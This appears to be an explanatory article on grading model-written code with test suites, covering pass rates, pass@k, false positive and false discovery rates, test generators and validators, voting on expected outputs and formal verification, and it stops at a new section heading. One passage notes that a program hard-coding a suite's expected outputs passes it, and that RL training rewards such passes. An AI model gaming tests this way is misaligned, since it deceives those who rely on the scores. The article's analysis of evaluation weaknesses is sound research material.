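# Grading generated code with test suites: noisy tests, filtering rules and wrong verdicts

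## How a test suite grades a program

In automatic grading of generated code, the candidate is the program a language model has written. A grader runs it on a fixed set of inputs, compares each output with the one a correct program would give, and accepts or rejects the candidate based on the results. An input and its expected output form a test case, and the full set of test cases is a test suite. Programming contests grade human entries this way, and researchers who build and measure code-writing models have adopted the method.

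An alternative is to compare the candidate's text with a known good solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the code model Codex, using HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They scored Codex's programs with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Two correct programs can look very different, and changing one character can break a program that otherwise matches the known solution. Running the code avoids both problems, but the grade then depends on which tests are chosen.

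### One problem, from statement to verdict

"Backspace" is a medium-difficulty problem from the contest site Codeforces. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) use it to introduce their code-writing system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. The input is two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. A person types s from left to right and may press Backspace instead of typing any given letter. Each press deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the person can end up with t on the screen, and NO otherwise.

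The problem statement gives four example pairs, which can serve as a suite of four tests. The last three columns show what three wrong programs print.

| s | t | Expected | "Is t a subsequence of s?" | Always "NO" | "Does s end in t?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | YES | NO (wrong) | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO | YES (wrong) | NO | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES | YES | NO (wrong) | YES |

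For each row, the grader runs the candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits running time and memory and keeps a faulty or malicious program away from the rest of the machine. The contest allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes for Backspace. The grader feeds in s and t and compares what the program prints with the expected output. A crash or a timeout counts as a failed test. The grader issues its verdict after the last row, and usually one failure is enough to reject the candidate.

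Pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter of s skips that letter and also deletes the last letter on the screen, if there is one. A hasty reader might miss the deletion and write a program that answers YES whenever t is a subsequence of s, meaning that the letters of t occur in s in the right order, perhaps with gaps. The subsequence program passes three tests and fails on the one where s is ababa and t is bb. To get bb, the typist would have to lose only the single a between the two b's, and no sequence of keys does that. A correct program can work from the right-hand ends of both strings, dropping the last letter of each when they match and the last two letters of s when they differ.

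The last column is more worrying, because a program that only checks whether s ends in t passes all four tests even though it is wrong. Take s = abc and t = a. The typist types a, types b, and presses Backspace in place of c, which leaves a, so the answer is YES, but the program prints NO. The suite would reject the program if it included this pair.

Real contests use longer, hidden suites for this reason, but no finite suite catches every wrong program. The strings in the first row have only five and two letters, yet there are 26⁷ possible inputs of that size, about 8 billion, and Backspace allows strings of 100,000 letters. A program that stores the expected outputs for a suite's inputs and prints nonsense for all others will pass that suite. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) call their unit test results "error-free" but specify that they mean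 only the test outcomes, since a finite suite does not establish correctness on every input. If the test itself is right, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a program.

### Two meanings of "pass rate"

The subsequence program passes three tests of four, so one could say that its pass rate is 75%. Researchers also use "pass rate" for the share of programs that pass every test, and the two numbers can be very far apart. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large benchmark of coding problems, reports both under separate names. Let $r_{p,c}$ be 1 if the program for problem $p$ passes test $c$ and 0 if it fails, with $P$ problems and $C_p$ tests for problem $p$. Then

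$$\text{test case average}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{C_p}\sum_{c=1}^{C_p} r_{p,c}$$

$$\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\;\prod_{c=1}^{C_p} r_{p,c}$$

The product in the lower formula makes the grading all-or-nothing, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. With ten problems and ten tests each, a model that passes nine tests on every problem has a test case average of 90% and a strict accuracy of 0%. A model that solves five problems and fails every test on the other five gets 50% on both measures, so its average is lower even though it wrote five working programs and the first model wrote none.

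The share of tests a program passes doesn't measure how much of the job it does. In Backspace, the program that always prints NO passes half the tests without using the input. The share also depends on how the tests are packaged. Codeforces puts the four example pairs in a single input file, so by the contest's own count the subsequence program passes zero of one test instead of three of four. Under all-or-nothing grading, it fails either way.

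The softer measure is still used because strict scores can be too low to tell models apart. They were that low on APPS in 2021, and the APPS paper predicted that later work would drop the average once models improved. Chen and colleagues dropped it within months, but the softer measure returned to use when tasks got harder. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 compiled programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, using each program and its documentation but not its source code. The suites have a median of 770 tests per task. No model passed every test on any task, so the strict measure, "% Resolved", was zero for all nine. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them in May 2026, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

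Yang and colleagues therefore also report "% Tests Passed", but only for comparing models with one another, because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. They found that a trivially wrong dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average without quality control, for instance because a test checked only that the program exited normally. An automatic check for such weak tests reduced this to 3.7%. They then deleted every test that the dummy still passed.

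Under all-or-nothing scoring, one faulty test can reject every correct program. Adding a test to a suite can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports that the scores of all its models fall as the number of tests grows, and takes this as a sign that small suites let wrong programs through. That is probably most of the explanation, but faulty tests would also lower scores, so the two causes can't be told apart from the fall alone.

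### Several attempts at one problem

A model can write many candidates for the same problem, and for some purposes one that works is enough. Chen and colleagues score this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates passes every test. Generating exactly k candidates and looking at the result gives a noisy estimate. They generated n = 200 per problem instead, counted the c candidates that passed, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

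$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$, also written C(n,k), is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The denominator counts all batches of k candidates and the numerator counts the batches that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that a random batch contains no success. Suppose 3 of 10 candidates pass and k = 2. There are 45 pairs, and 21 of them come entirely from the seven failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.30 here.

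A shortcut would be to take the 30% and compute 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It is too low because it assumes the first candidate is put back before the next is drawn, so the same failing candidate can be drawn twice. At k = 5, the shortcut gives 0.83, while the proper formula gives 0.92.

Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score substantially. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100. But the formula counts any candidate that passes the suite as a success, so generating more candidates also makes it more likely that a wrong one passes. If a model never solves a problem, but each of its wrong candidates has a 1% chance of passing weak tests, its pass@100 on that problem is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

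Contests penalise wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues use a stricter variant, n@k. The system may write k candidates but submit only n of them, usually ten, to the hidden tests. It must choose which to submit using only what a human contestant could see.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A candidate is either correct or wrong, and the suite either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Backspace has an example of each.

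| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | True positive: the program that works from the right-hand ends | False negative: the same program printing "Yes", when the grader insists on "YES" |
| Wrong program | False positive: the program that checks whether s ends in t | True negative: the subsequence program |

The false negative in the table can happen in practice. The Backspace statement allows the answer in any mix of upper and lower case, so a grader that compares outputs character by character would reject correct programs.

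*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and wrong. It measures the suite's accuracy with two rates, using 1.72 million contest submissions whose status is already known. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. *AetherCode* (2025), another contest benchmark, uses the same rates and takes a high TPR as a sign that the tests are valid and a high TNR as a sign that they are thorough.

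The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, which is 1 − TNR. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. One can be several times the other. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 correct and 900 wrong, and the suite accepts 90 of the correct ones and 45 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false discovery rate is 45 out of 135, or 33%.

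Researchers publish both quantities under the name "false positive rate". Gupta and Joshi's survey of errors in automatic grading, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), divides by all wrong responses, as does *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026). Li and colleagues took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved, read one accepted program for each, and counted how many were wrong. Their "false positive rate" of 30% for HumanEval is therefore a false discovery rate, and nobody can convert it into a rate over all wrong programs without knowing what share of all the candidates was correct. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes a contest-solving system that generates extra tests for its own drafts, uses "false positive" to mean a correct program that fails a noisy test. This is the opposite of the meaning in the table above, though it makes sense if one thinks of a failed test as an alarm.

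### Uses of the verdict

The most visible use of a test suite's verdicts is in benchmark scores. Strict accuracy, "% Resolved" and pass@k are all based on counts of accepted programs. Verdicts are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several programs for the same problem, the suite accepts some of them, and the training procedure makes programs like the accepted ones more likely. The reward is often 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, though some developers use the share of tests passed.

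Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that such training treats a pass as proof that the program is correct. A wrong program that passes a weak suite once will pass it every time, so the suite's mistakes do not average out like random noise. Suites can be very weak. For example, MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem, while MBPP+, an extended version, has about 105.

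Researchers also use verdicts as labels for which programs are correct. Plesner and colleagues had language models judge code by predicting, without running it, whether it would pass each test, and then ran the tests to measure how often the judges were right. In that experiment, the test result is the right answer by definition. The same labels are riskier for measuring whether a judge can recognise correct code, because a judge that spots a bug the suite misses will be marked wrong.

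## Generating test inputs and checking that they are legal

Contest platforms publish their problems but not most of their tests. Codeforces shows tests on its result pages after a contest, but it cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. Li and colleagues found this when they gathered data for AlphaCode. A short Backspace test such as "ababa" and "ba" appears in full, but one with two strings of 100,000 letters does not. AtCoder, also a large contest site, used to release its official tests and no longer does. Researchers can still submit a program to Codeforces and read the verdict. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this to label part of their data, but they consider it far too slow for reinforcement learning, where every program the model writes needs a verdict.

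Researchers make their own tests, using correct solutions that are easy to find. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 problems have both a public statement and a known correct solution. If a problem has only one right answer for a given input, running the correct solution on that input gives the expected output. Much of the effort therefore goes into generating the inputs.

### What an illegal input does to the verdict

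A problem statement sets limits on the input that contestants may rely on, and an input that breaks a limit is illegal. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, where the program receives a directed graph (a set of numbered points joined by arrows) and must list the points so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. The statement guarantees that the graph has no cycle, because a cycle makes such a list impossible.

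Suppose a test has three points, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. One textbook method is to print a point that has no incoming arrow, delete it, and repeat. Every point has an incoming arrow, so a program that uses this method prints nothing. Another textbook method is to follow the arrows as far as they go and list the points in reverse order. A program that does this without checking for cycles prints all three points. Both programs are correct, since the task covers only graphs without cycles. But if the grader uses the deletion program's empty output as the expected output, it will reject the program that follows arrows.

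The same test accepts a program that prints nothing on any input, though almost any legal test would reject it. Illegal inputs can therefore cause false positives as well as false negatives. They can't undo a rejection by another test, but they take up places in the suite that useful tests could have had. If the grader uses a checker to examine whether the printed order is valid, the problem becomes unsolvable, because no order is valid for a graph with a cycle and the checker rejects every program.

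### Mutating the public tests

For CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, Li and colleagues made new inputs in 2022 by randomly altering existing ones. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. They report that 6.3% of problems ended up with fewer than 200 new tests because of complex input formats, but that figure almost certainly excludes the training problems, which average only 79 generated tests.

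Mutation is easy to automate because it requires no understanding of the problem, but for the same reason it can produce illegal inputs. Changing one letter to another in a Backspace file gives a new legal pair of strings. But the file begins with the number of pairs, and raising that number from 4 to 5 without adding a pair makes the file illegal.

Some violations are harder to spot because the input's format and range of values are valid. He and colleagues use a Codeforces problem about sticks as an example in their prompts. The input is a list of stick lengths that cannot form a convex polygon, and the program must find the shortest extra stick that would make one possible. Sticks can form a polygon only if the longest is shorter than all the others combined, so 1, 2, 1 is a legal input, and the answer is 1. Raising the first number by one gives 2, 2, 1, which is illegal because those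 sticks already form a triangle. Two programs that agree on every legal input can print different answers for this one. A program that computes "twice the longest, minus the sum, plus one" prints 0, while a program that searches upwards from length 1 prints 1.

If the 30 solutions include both kinds of program, their outputs differ and the test is removed. If all 30 use the formula, the test stays in the suite with 0 as its expected output, and a correct program that searches will later fail it.

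Mutated inputs also stay about as long as the ones they came from. If the platform has cut off every long test, changing letters in the short ones will not produce a string of 100,000 letters.

### Having a model write the inputs

Unlike random mutation, a language model can take account of the constraints in the problem statement. For *TACO*, a dataset of about 26,000 programming problems, Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write test inputs directly. They ran 30 verified solutions on each input, kept the inputs on which the outputs agreed, and repeated the process, aiming for at least 200 tests per problem. The 1,000 problems in the test set average 202 tests. The training set, which makes up most of the dataset, averages only 52 per problem, well short of the target.

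The model may still break a constraint that it has read. Input size is a harder limitation to overcome, because the model has to write out every character itself. Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot print a graph with a million points. An example from He and colleagues concerns AceCoder, a method in which the model writes the inputs and expected outputs together. For a problem about a cafeteria with up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, none of the 16 tests that AceCoder produced has more than five of either. Such small inputs can reveal logic errors, but even a slow program can process them quickly.

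He and colleagues measured how much this matters by grading programs from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with different parts of their own test suites. When they used only the inputs that a model had written directly, 42% of the accepted programs were correct, averaged over difficulty levels. The figure was 79% with the full suites, where most of the added tests came from generator programs.

### Having a model write a generator

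A generator is a program that prints test inputs, and a few lines of code can print 100,000 letters as easily as ten. GPT-4o wrote the generators for HardTests, a dataset by He and colleagues. Everything the model wrote for the dataset cost an average of 23 cents per problem. HardTests combines four types of input, and the last column of the table shows what each could look like for Backspace.

| Type | How the input is made | Number | Possible input for Backspace |
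|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model writes it, in at most 300 characters | 10 | s = abcab, t = ab |
| Range-based | A generator draws random values within the limits | 20 | Two long random strings |
| Stratified | A separate generator for each kind of answer | 10 per kind | A random s, with t made by pressing Backspace at random places |
| Hacking | A generator aimed at one way of getting the problem wrong | 10 per way | A t that is a subsequence of s but that nobody can type |

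Stratified inputs are for problems like Backspace, where two long random strings s and t almost always give the answer NO. A program that always prints NO would pass a suite of such inputs. Generating t from s guarantees a YES. For these problems, He and colleagues leave out the range-based inputs.

For the hacking type, the model first describes some flawed solutions and the situations in which they fail, then writes a generator for each situation. One example in the prompt is the problem of deciding whether a number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A flawed program outputs yes for every even number, which is wrong only for 2, so the generator always prints 2.

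A good generator constructs inputs so that they are always legal. For the sticks problem, drawing lengths at random would almost never give a legal list. He et al. instead suggest choosing the longest stick first, then splitting a total no greater than its length among the others. Their prompt forbids loops that keep drawing random values until a constraint holds, because they may never end.

Generators can still produce illegal inputs, as one that He and colleagues print as an example does. The problem gives two numbers, n and m, neither above 500 million, and asks whether repeatedly multiplying n by 2 or 3 can produce m. To get a pair with the answer yes, the generator starts from n and multiplies by 2 or 3 up to 20 times, stopping early once the result exceeds 500 million. It then prints the final result as m, so most of its outputs are above the limit.

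HardTests catches illegal inputs with a validator, a program that reads an input and checks whether it is legal. GPT-4o also writes the validator. The prompt tells the model to treat every "it is guaranteed that" in the problem statement as a condition to check, since an unchecked guarantee may not hold. The model may skip a condition if checking it would take too long or make the code too complex. In one of the examples, a full check would require solving the problem itself, so the legality of the tests depends on the generator alone.

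He et al. tried this on 32,500 problems and obtained tests for 81.9% of them. The pipeline produced no valid inputs for 3.7%. Most of the other failures came from the solutions used to compute the outputs.

### The generator and validator of CodeContests+

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the CodeContests tests with a similar division of labour, in which one language model agent writes the generator and another writes the validator. They describe the checks between the two programs in more detail.

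The generator agent reads the problem statement, summarises the constraints, and lists mistakes that contestants might make and corner cases that could expose them. It then writes a C++ program that takes settings on the command line, along with about 20 commands for running it. In one published example, the input is a garden of at most 200 squares with a number of flowers on each, and a solution must connect up to seven important squares with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The commands set the garden's height and width, the number of important squares and a pattern. One command produces a garden with a single square, and others produce a 10 by 20 garden with important squares in the corners or a garden with 1,000 flowers on every square.

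Each command must give the same input on every machine so that laboratories using the same dataset grade with the same tests. The generator must therefore take its random numbers from testlib, a C++ library that Codeforces developed for problem setters. Testlib computes the seed, the number that determines all the random choices, from the text of the command, and the agent may not change the seed itself. Adding a meaningless label to the end of an old command produces a new input by changing only the seed. Wang and colleagues released versions with one to five runs of each command, averaging from 25 to 98 tests per problem.

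The validator agent also starts from the problem statement. It lists the permitted ranges, the format and any structural conditions, such as the absence of cycles, and writes a program that checks them. When an input breaks a condition, the validator reports which one and, where possible, on which line. The generator agent receives these reports, along with any compilation errors and timeouts, and revises its program and commands until every input passes.

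Wang and colleagues check the validator by running it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which are legal by definition. If the validator rejects one, the validator agent gets the sample and the error message and tries again. This catches validators that are too strict, but a validator that accepted everything would also pass. If the validator agent overlooks a constraint and the generator breaks it, the illegal inputs go into the dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic remedy for this.

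Their own sample validator, more than 200 lines long, shows how easily this happens. It checks inputs for a map-colouring problem in which each file may contain at most 35 maps, and the countries on a map, which are polygons, may not overlap. The validator never counts the maps. It detects overlap by looking for corners of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross. Two identical squares in the same position have neither, so they pass as separate countries. People make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test for a problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest.

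*AutoCode* (2025) describes a system for setting contest problems in which a model writes 40 inputs for checking validators. Ten are legal, and the other 30 are illegal but would become legal after a small change. The model then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. A validator that accepts everything would classify only 10 of the 40 correctly. But the same model writes both the validators and the illegal inputs, so if it overlooks a constraint in the problem statement, the inputs may not test that constraint either.

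Researchers still use the basic pattern. In *Solvita* (2026), a contest-solving system, a model writes both programs with testlib. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a model-written Python program that prints YES or NO for each input.

### How many of the mutated tests were illegal

Wang and colleagues also ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. The rest, nearly 390,000 tests, had already passed the filter that required 30 correct solutions to print the same output. So agreement among even 30 correct solutions doesn't reliably show that an input is legal.

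Illegal tests aren't always harmful, so the share of harmful tests may be less than a third. In the problem about sums of two even numbers, raising an input of 100 to 101 makes it illegal, but correct programs will normally still answer no, as they should. Harm comes from inputs like the cyclic graph, where breaking the rule leaves the question without a meaningful answer. The 67.1% figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of illegal input. It also depends on the validators being right, since overly strict ones make it too low and lenient ones make it too high. *CodeHacker* (2026) documents faulty CodeContests+ validators for two Codeforces problems.

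However, Wang and colleagues found over 4,000 problems on which the CodeContests suites rejected nearly all correct submissions. They name two main causes, illegal inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers.

### Agreement in place of a validator

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks inputs with two reference solutions instead of a written validator. A model sees the problem statement and an accepted solution, then writes one generator for 80 regular inputs and another for 20 corner cases. Both reference solutions run on every input under the problem's time and memory limits. If they give the same output, the input and output become a test. If they disagree, crash or run out of time, the error goes back to the model, which revises the generator. Fu and colleagues stop after three rounds, because the first two were enough for around 80% of problems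 and the third added little. The finished dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

Their reason is that an input can satisfy every written constraint and still make correct solutions disagree, for instance through rounding errors. That is true, and a validator would miss such inputs. But agreement between two solutions is a weaker check on legality than agreement among the 30 used for CodeContests, which still let in many illegal tests. In the sticks problem, two solutions that use the same formula will always agree on 0. A model given the problem statement probably produces fewer illegal inputs than blind mutation does, so the check has fewer to catch. Fu and colleagues do not report what share of their tests is legal.

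They also include "invalid inputs" in their description of corner cases. Testing these is good practice for ordinary software, since users do enter invalid data. But a contest program isn't required to handle such inputs, so a test that contains one can only make the grade less reliable.

### Revising the generator with known solutions

These checks examine only the input or the outputs of correct solutions, so they don't show whether a test catches wrong programs. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses wrong submissions. Each problem has a pool of past submissions with known labels, on average 309 correct and 594 wrong.

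GPT-5 first writes a generator and a set of commands, much as in CodeContests+, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. Cai and colleagues then run the tests on the submissions and compile a report of the correct programs that the tests rejected, the wrong programs that they accepted, and error logs from the generator and the reference solution. The model looks for the causes and edits the relevant lines of the generator instead of rewriting it. It also replaces commands that perform poorly and adds new ones. The cycle ends when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds.

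In the topological sorting problem, a generator that draws arrows at random would soon produce a cycle, and correct programs would start to fail. The report would show those failures even if no validator had checked for cycles. The model could then put the points in a random order and draw arrows only from earlier points to later ones. Similarly, if a Backspace suite accepted a program that checks only whether s ends in t, that would prompt the model to write a command that produces pairs like abc and a.

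Over three rounds, the average TPR rose only from 86.0% to 89.4%, with nearly all of the gain in the first round, and the average TNR only from 89.4% to 90.9%. The average TPR stayed below the 95% target, so many problems must have gone through all three rounds without reaching it. Cai and colleagues measured these rates on the same pool of submissions that had guided the revisions, so the tests may be worse at catching mistakes that don't appear in the pool.

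The method needs many labelled submissions, which a newly written problem does not have, and the labels have to be right. Wang and colleagues show a submission that passed all the official Codeforces tests but outputs 2 on one of their generated inputs, where the correct answer is 3. If that program were labelled "correct", the report would list it as wrongly rejected, which would push the model towards removing a good test.

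## Deciding what the correct output is

The expected output for a legal input usually comes from a reference solution. Researchers trust a reference solution because it passed earlier tests, but it can still be wrong on cases those tests left out. If it is wrong on a case, a candidate that handles that case correctly will fail.

### Errors in reference solutions and official tests

HumanEval came with a hand-written reference solution for each problem. EvalPlus, a project that adds many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, found 18 defects in these solutions, about one for every nine problems. The defects included missed edge cases, bad logic and poor performance. One faulty reference checks whether a date is valid. For April, June, September and November, it should reject days below 1 or above 30. But the programmer left out a pair of brackets, and Python groups "and" before "or", so the code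 rejects days above 30 in every month. If a test includes 31 December 1999, this reference gives "not valid" as the expected answer, and every correct program fails the test.

Some of the tests in MBPP were wrong. EvalPlus therefore cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 in April 2024 and told users to expect scores about 4 percentage points higher. A model that solved 70% of the old set but none of the 21 deleted tasks would gain 3.9 points without improving.

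In June 2024, EvalPlus also replaced three reference solutions. One of them converts names such as python_program to camel case, and the new version in the repair script *fix v020* returns pythonProgram. Some programmers also count PythonProgram as camel case, so the correct output depends partly on convention. Zhang cites a 2026 error report on the same task.

Contest organisers make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues attribute the faulty test in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC finals to an error by the problem setter. Faulty tests don't always change the results. After one of its contests, the University of Waterloo withdrew five inputs that violated the problem's specification and regraded every submission. No verdict changed, because every program that had failed on those inputs also failed on a valid input.

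### Agreement among correct solutions

For AlphaCode's dataset, Li and colleagues required 30 correct solutions to agree on the output. This gives some protection against a bug in any one solution, since a wrong expected output can get through only if all 30 make the same mistake. That is more likely than it sounds, because the solutions all count as correct for passing the same contest tests. If those tests leave out a case that many contestants misread, all 30 solutions may get it wrong.

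The rule also discards good inputs when a problem has several valid answers. In topological sorting with three points and a single arrow from 1 to 2, the orders 1 2 3, 1 3 2 and 3 1 2 are all valid, so 30 correct solutions may well disagree. If there is also an arrow from 2 to 3, only 1 2 3 is valid and the solutions all agree. The remaining inputs will mostly have only one valid answer, and a program that can only follow a single chain of arrows may pass them all.

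Li and colleagues estimated how common such problems are from disagreement among correct human solutions. They assumed that a problem had several valid answers if, on some test, these solutions gave at least five different outputs, or two different outputs each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of their validation problems met this condition. For these, they took the most common human output as the expected one, so a correct program with a different valid answer fails. They considered accepting any output from a human solution, but found this let through many more wrong programs.

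### A vote among model-written solutions

A newly invented problem has no human solutions to run. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, had language models write the problems, the inputs and several solutions to each problem, then used a vote to choose the expected outputs. If $A^1,\dots,A^m$ are the solutions and $x_i$ is an input, the expected output is the one that most solutions print:

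$$\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_y\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[A^j(x_i)=y\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The same procedure, which Wu and colleagues call dual verification, also selects one solution as training material:

1. Each input gets a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 4 according to its file size, with 4 for the largest quarter.
2. The tests go at random into two halves, one for scoring and one for confirmation.
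3. Each solution's score is the total weight of the tests in the scoring half on which it agrees with the vote. The solution with the highest score becomes the provisional winner.
4. The winner must also agree with the vote most often on the other half, where every test counts equally. If another solution does better there, the problem is dropped.

The scoring half becomes the test suite for reinforcement learning. Its expected outputs still come from the vote, even where the winning solution gives a different output.

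The confirmation step makes it harder for a solution to win by luck, but it can't detect a mistake that most solutions share, because the same vote labels both halves. For example, if five solutions try to decide whether a number is the sum of two positive even numbers, three of them might answer YES for every even number, including 2, for which the correct answer is NO.

| Input | Three flawed solutions | Two correct solutions | Vote | Correct answer |
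|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | YES | NO | YES | NO |
| 7 | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| 8 | YES | YES | YES | YES |
| 100 | YES | YES | YES | YES |

The flawed solutions agree with the vote on all four inputs, while the correct ones agree on only three. Whichever half input 2 falls into, a correct solution can't score higher than a flawed one. If the test for input 2 enters the suite, every correct program will fail it.

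Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on problems whose correct outputs they already had. They drew 500 problems, each with 20 tests, from TACO-verified, a checked version of the TACO dataset. They generated the solutions with DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns of the table show how the selected solution did on the true tests.

| Solutions voting | Voted outputs that are correct | True tests passed by the selected solution | Problems on which it passes all 20 |
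|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 91.79% | 84.20% |
| 8 | 94.73% | 92.15% | 85.00% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 92.50% | 85.80% |

When eight solutions vote on the expected output, 5.27% of the chosen outputs are wrong. Wu and colleagues call this a "false-positive rate", but it is a share of expected outputs, not of programs. Going from 4 solutions to 16 lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point. The rate would fall much faster if the solutions made mistakes independently. For example, if each solution independently gave a wrong yes-or-no answer 15% of the time, a majority vote among 5 would be wrong 2.7% of the time, and a majority vote among 15 would be wrong 0.06% of the time.

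Using different models helps somewhat. In another experiment with 500 TACO problems, two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 produced 92.55% correct outputs, compared with 89.91% for four from DeepSeek-R1. The figure in the table, also from four DeepSeek-R1 solutions, was 94.39%, so the error rate of about 5% is only a rough guide.

Agreement among solutions can also be a poor sign of a test's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues compared two ways of generating inputs, the solutions agreed more on inputs a model wrote directly than on those from a generator library (82.0% against 78.8%). But known correct solutions passed fewer of the directly written tests (77.4% against 87.9%).

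If each expected output in a 20-test suite had a 5% chance of being wrong, and errors were independent, all 20 would be right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two suites in three would therefore reject every correct program.

They aren't independent, as the table shows. With eight solutions voting, the selected solution passes 92.15% of the true tests. If its failures were scattered at random, it would pass all 20 tests on about 20% of problems, but it does so on 85%. On the other 15%, it fails about half the tests on average. A solution based on a misreading of the problem tends to fail on many inputs at once, and if most of the solutions share that misreading, the voted outputs for those inputs are wrong too. Wrong voted outputs therefore probably cluster as well, leaving most suites clean and a minority with many wrong outputs.

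TACO's problems were written for people to solve, while X-Coder's own are synthetic and may be unclear. Wu and colleagues dropped about 37% of the synthetic problems because GPT-5 passed none of the voted tests, which they took as a sign of a flawed problem. Human reviewers then examined 150 problems from the training set and judged 90.0% well-defined and the voted outputs correct for 87.3%.

Empty outputs made up 94% of the bad labels. They came from problems that asked for a function without saying what the program should read or print. Wu and colleagues added a filter to catch them. If it catches them all, fewer than 1% of problems would still have wrong outputs. That figure seems optimistic given the TACO results. Most of the synthetic problems are probably very hard by contest standards, so the reviewers may have missed some errors.

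### A formally verified program

Unlike tests and votes, which cover only the inputs that someone has tried, a proof can cover every legal input. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem has a formal specification, made up of a precondition that defines the legal inputs and a postcondition that defines which outputs are correct for a given input. The reference solution is written in Rust, and a tool called Verus checks a proof that its output satisfies the postcondition whenever the input satisfies the precondition.

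The verified program supplies the expected outputs for an average of 246 positive tests per problem. Verus also verifies that every input the generators produce meets the precondition. This is a much stronger check on legality than a model-written validator, provided the precondition matches the problem statement.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so the weak point is whether the specification matches the problem statement. Xie and colleagues therefore made negative tests, which pair a legal input with a wrong output. Most of the wrong outputs came from deliberately broken versions of the reference solution, and the rest were altered correct outputs. A postcondition that accepts a wrong output is incomplete. This method assumes that any output different from the reference solution's is wrong, which is true only if each input has a single correct output.

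The negative tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a LeetCode problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the output [−9, −8]. Human reviewers found another kind of gap in the specification for a problem about using up tomato and cheese slices to make burgers. It defined when a non-empty answer was allowed but not when one was required, so it accepted an empty answer even if a solution existed.

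Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications in total, or 13.1% of the benchmark. The expected outputs may still be correct where a specification was incomplete, because LeetCode or Codeforces also had to accept each reference solution. But a proof against an incomplete specification guaranteed less than it appeared to.

Verification is also hard to apply to some problems. Xie and colleagues excluded 2,294 problems at the start, mostly because they needed features such as floating-point numbers or priority queues. They gave up on another 354 when neither the coding agent nor a human expert could finish the proof in the time allowed. The most common obstacle was proving that a method finds the best possible answer. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the benchmark's problems, but given correct code and a specification, it produced a valid proof on the first attempt for only 13.8%. With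 up to ten rounds of repair, it produced valid proofs for 48.5% of a 200-problem subset.

### Comparing two outputs

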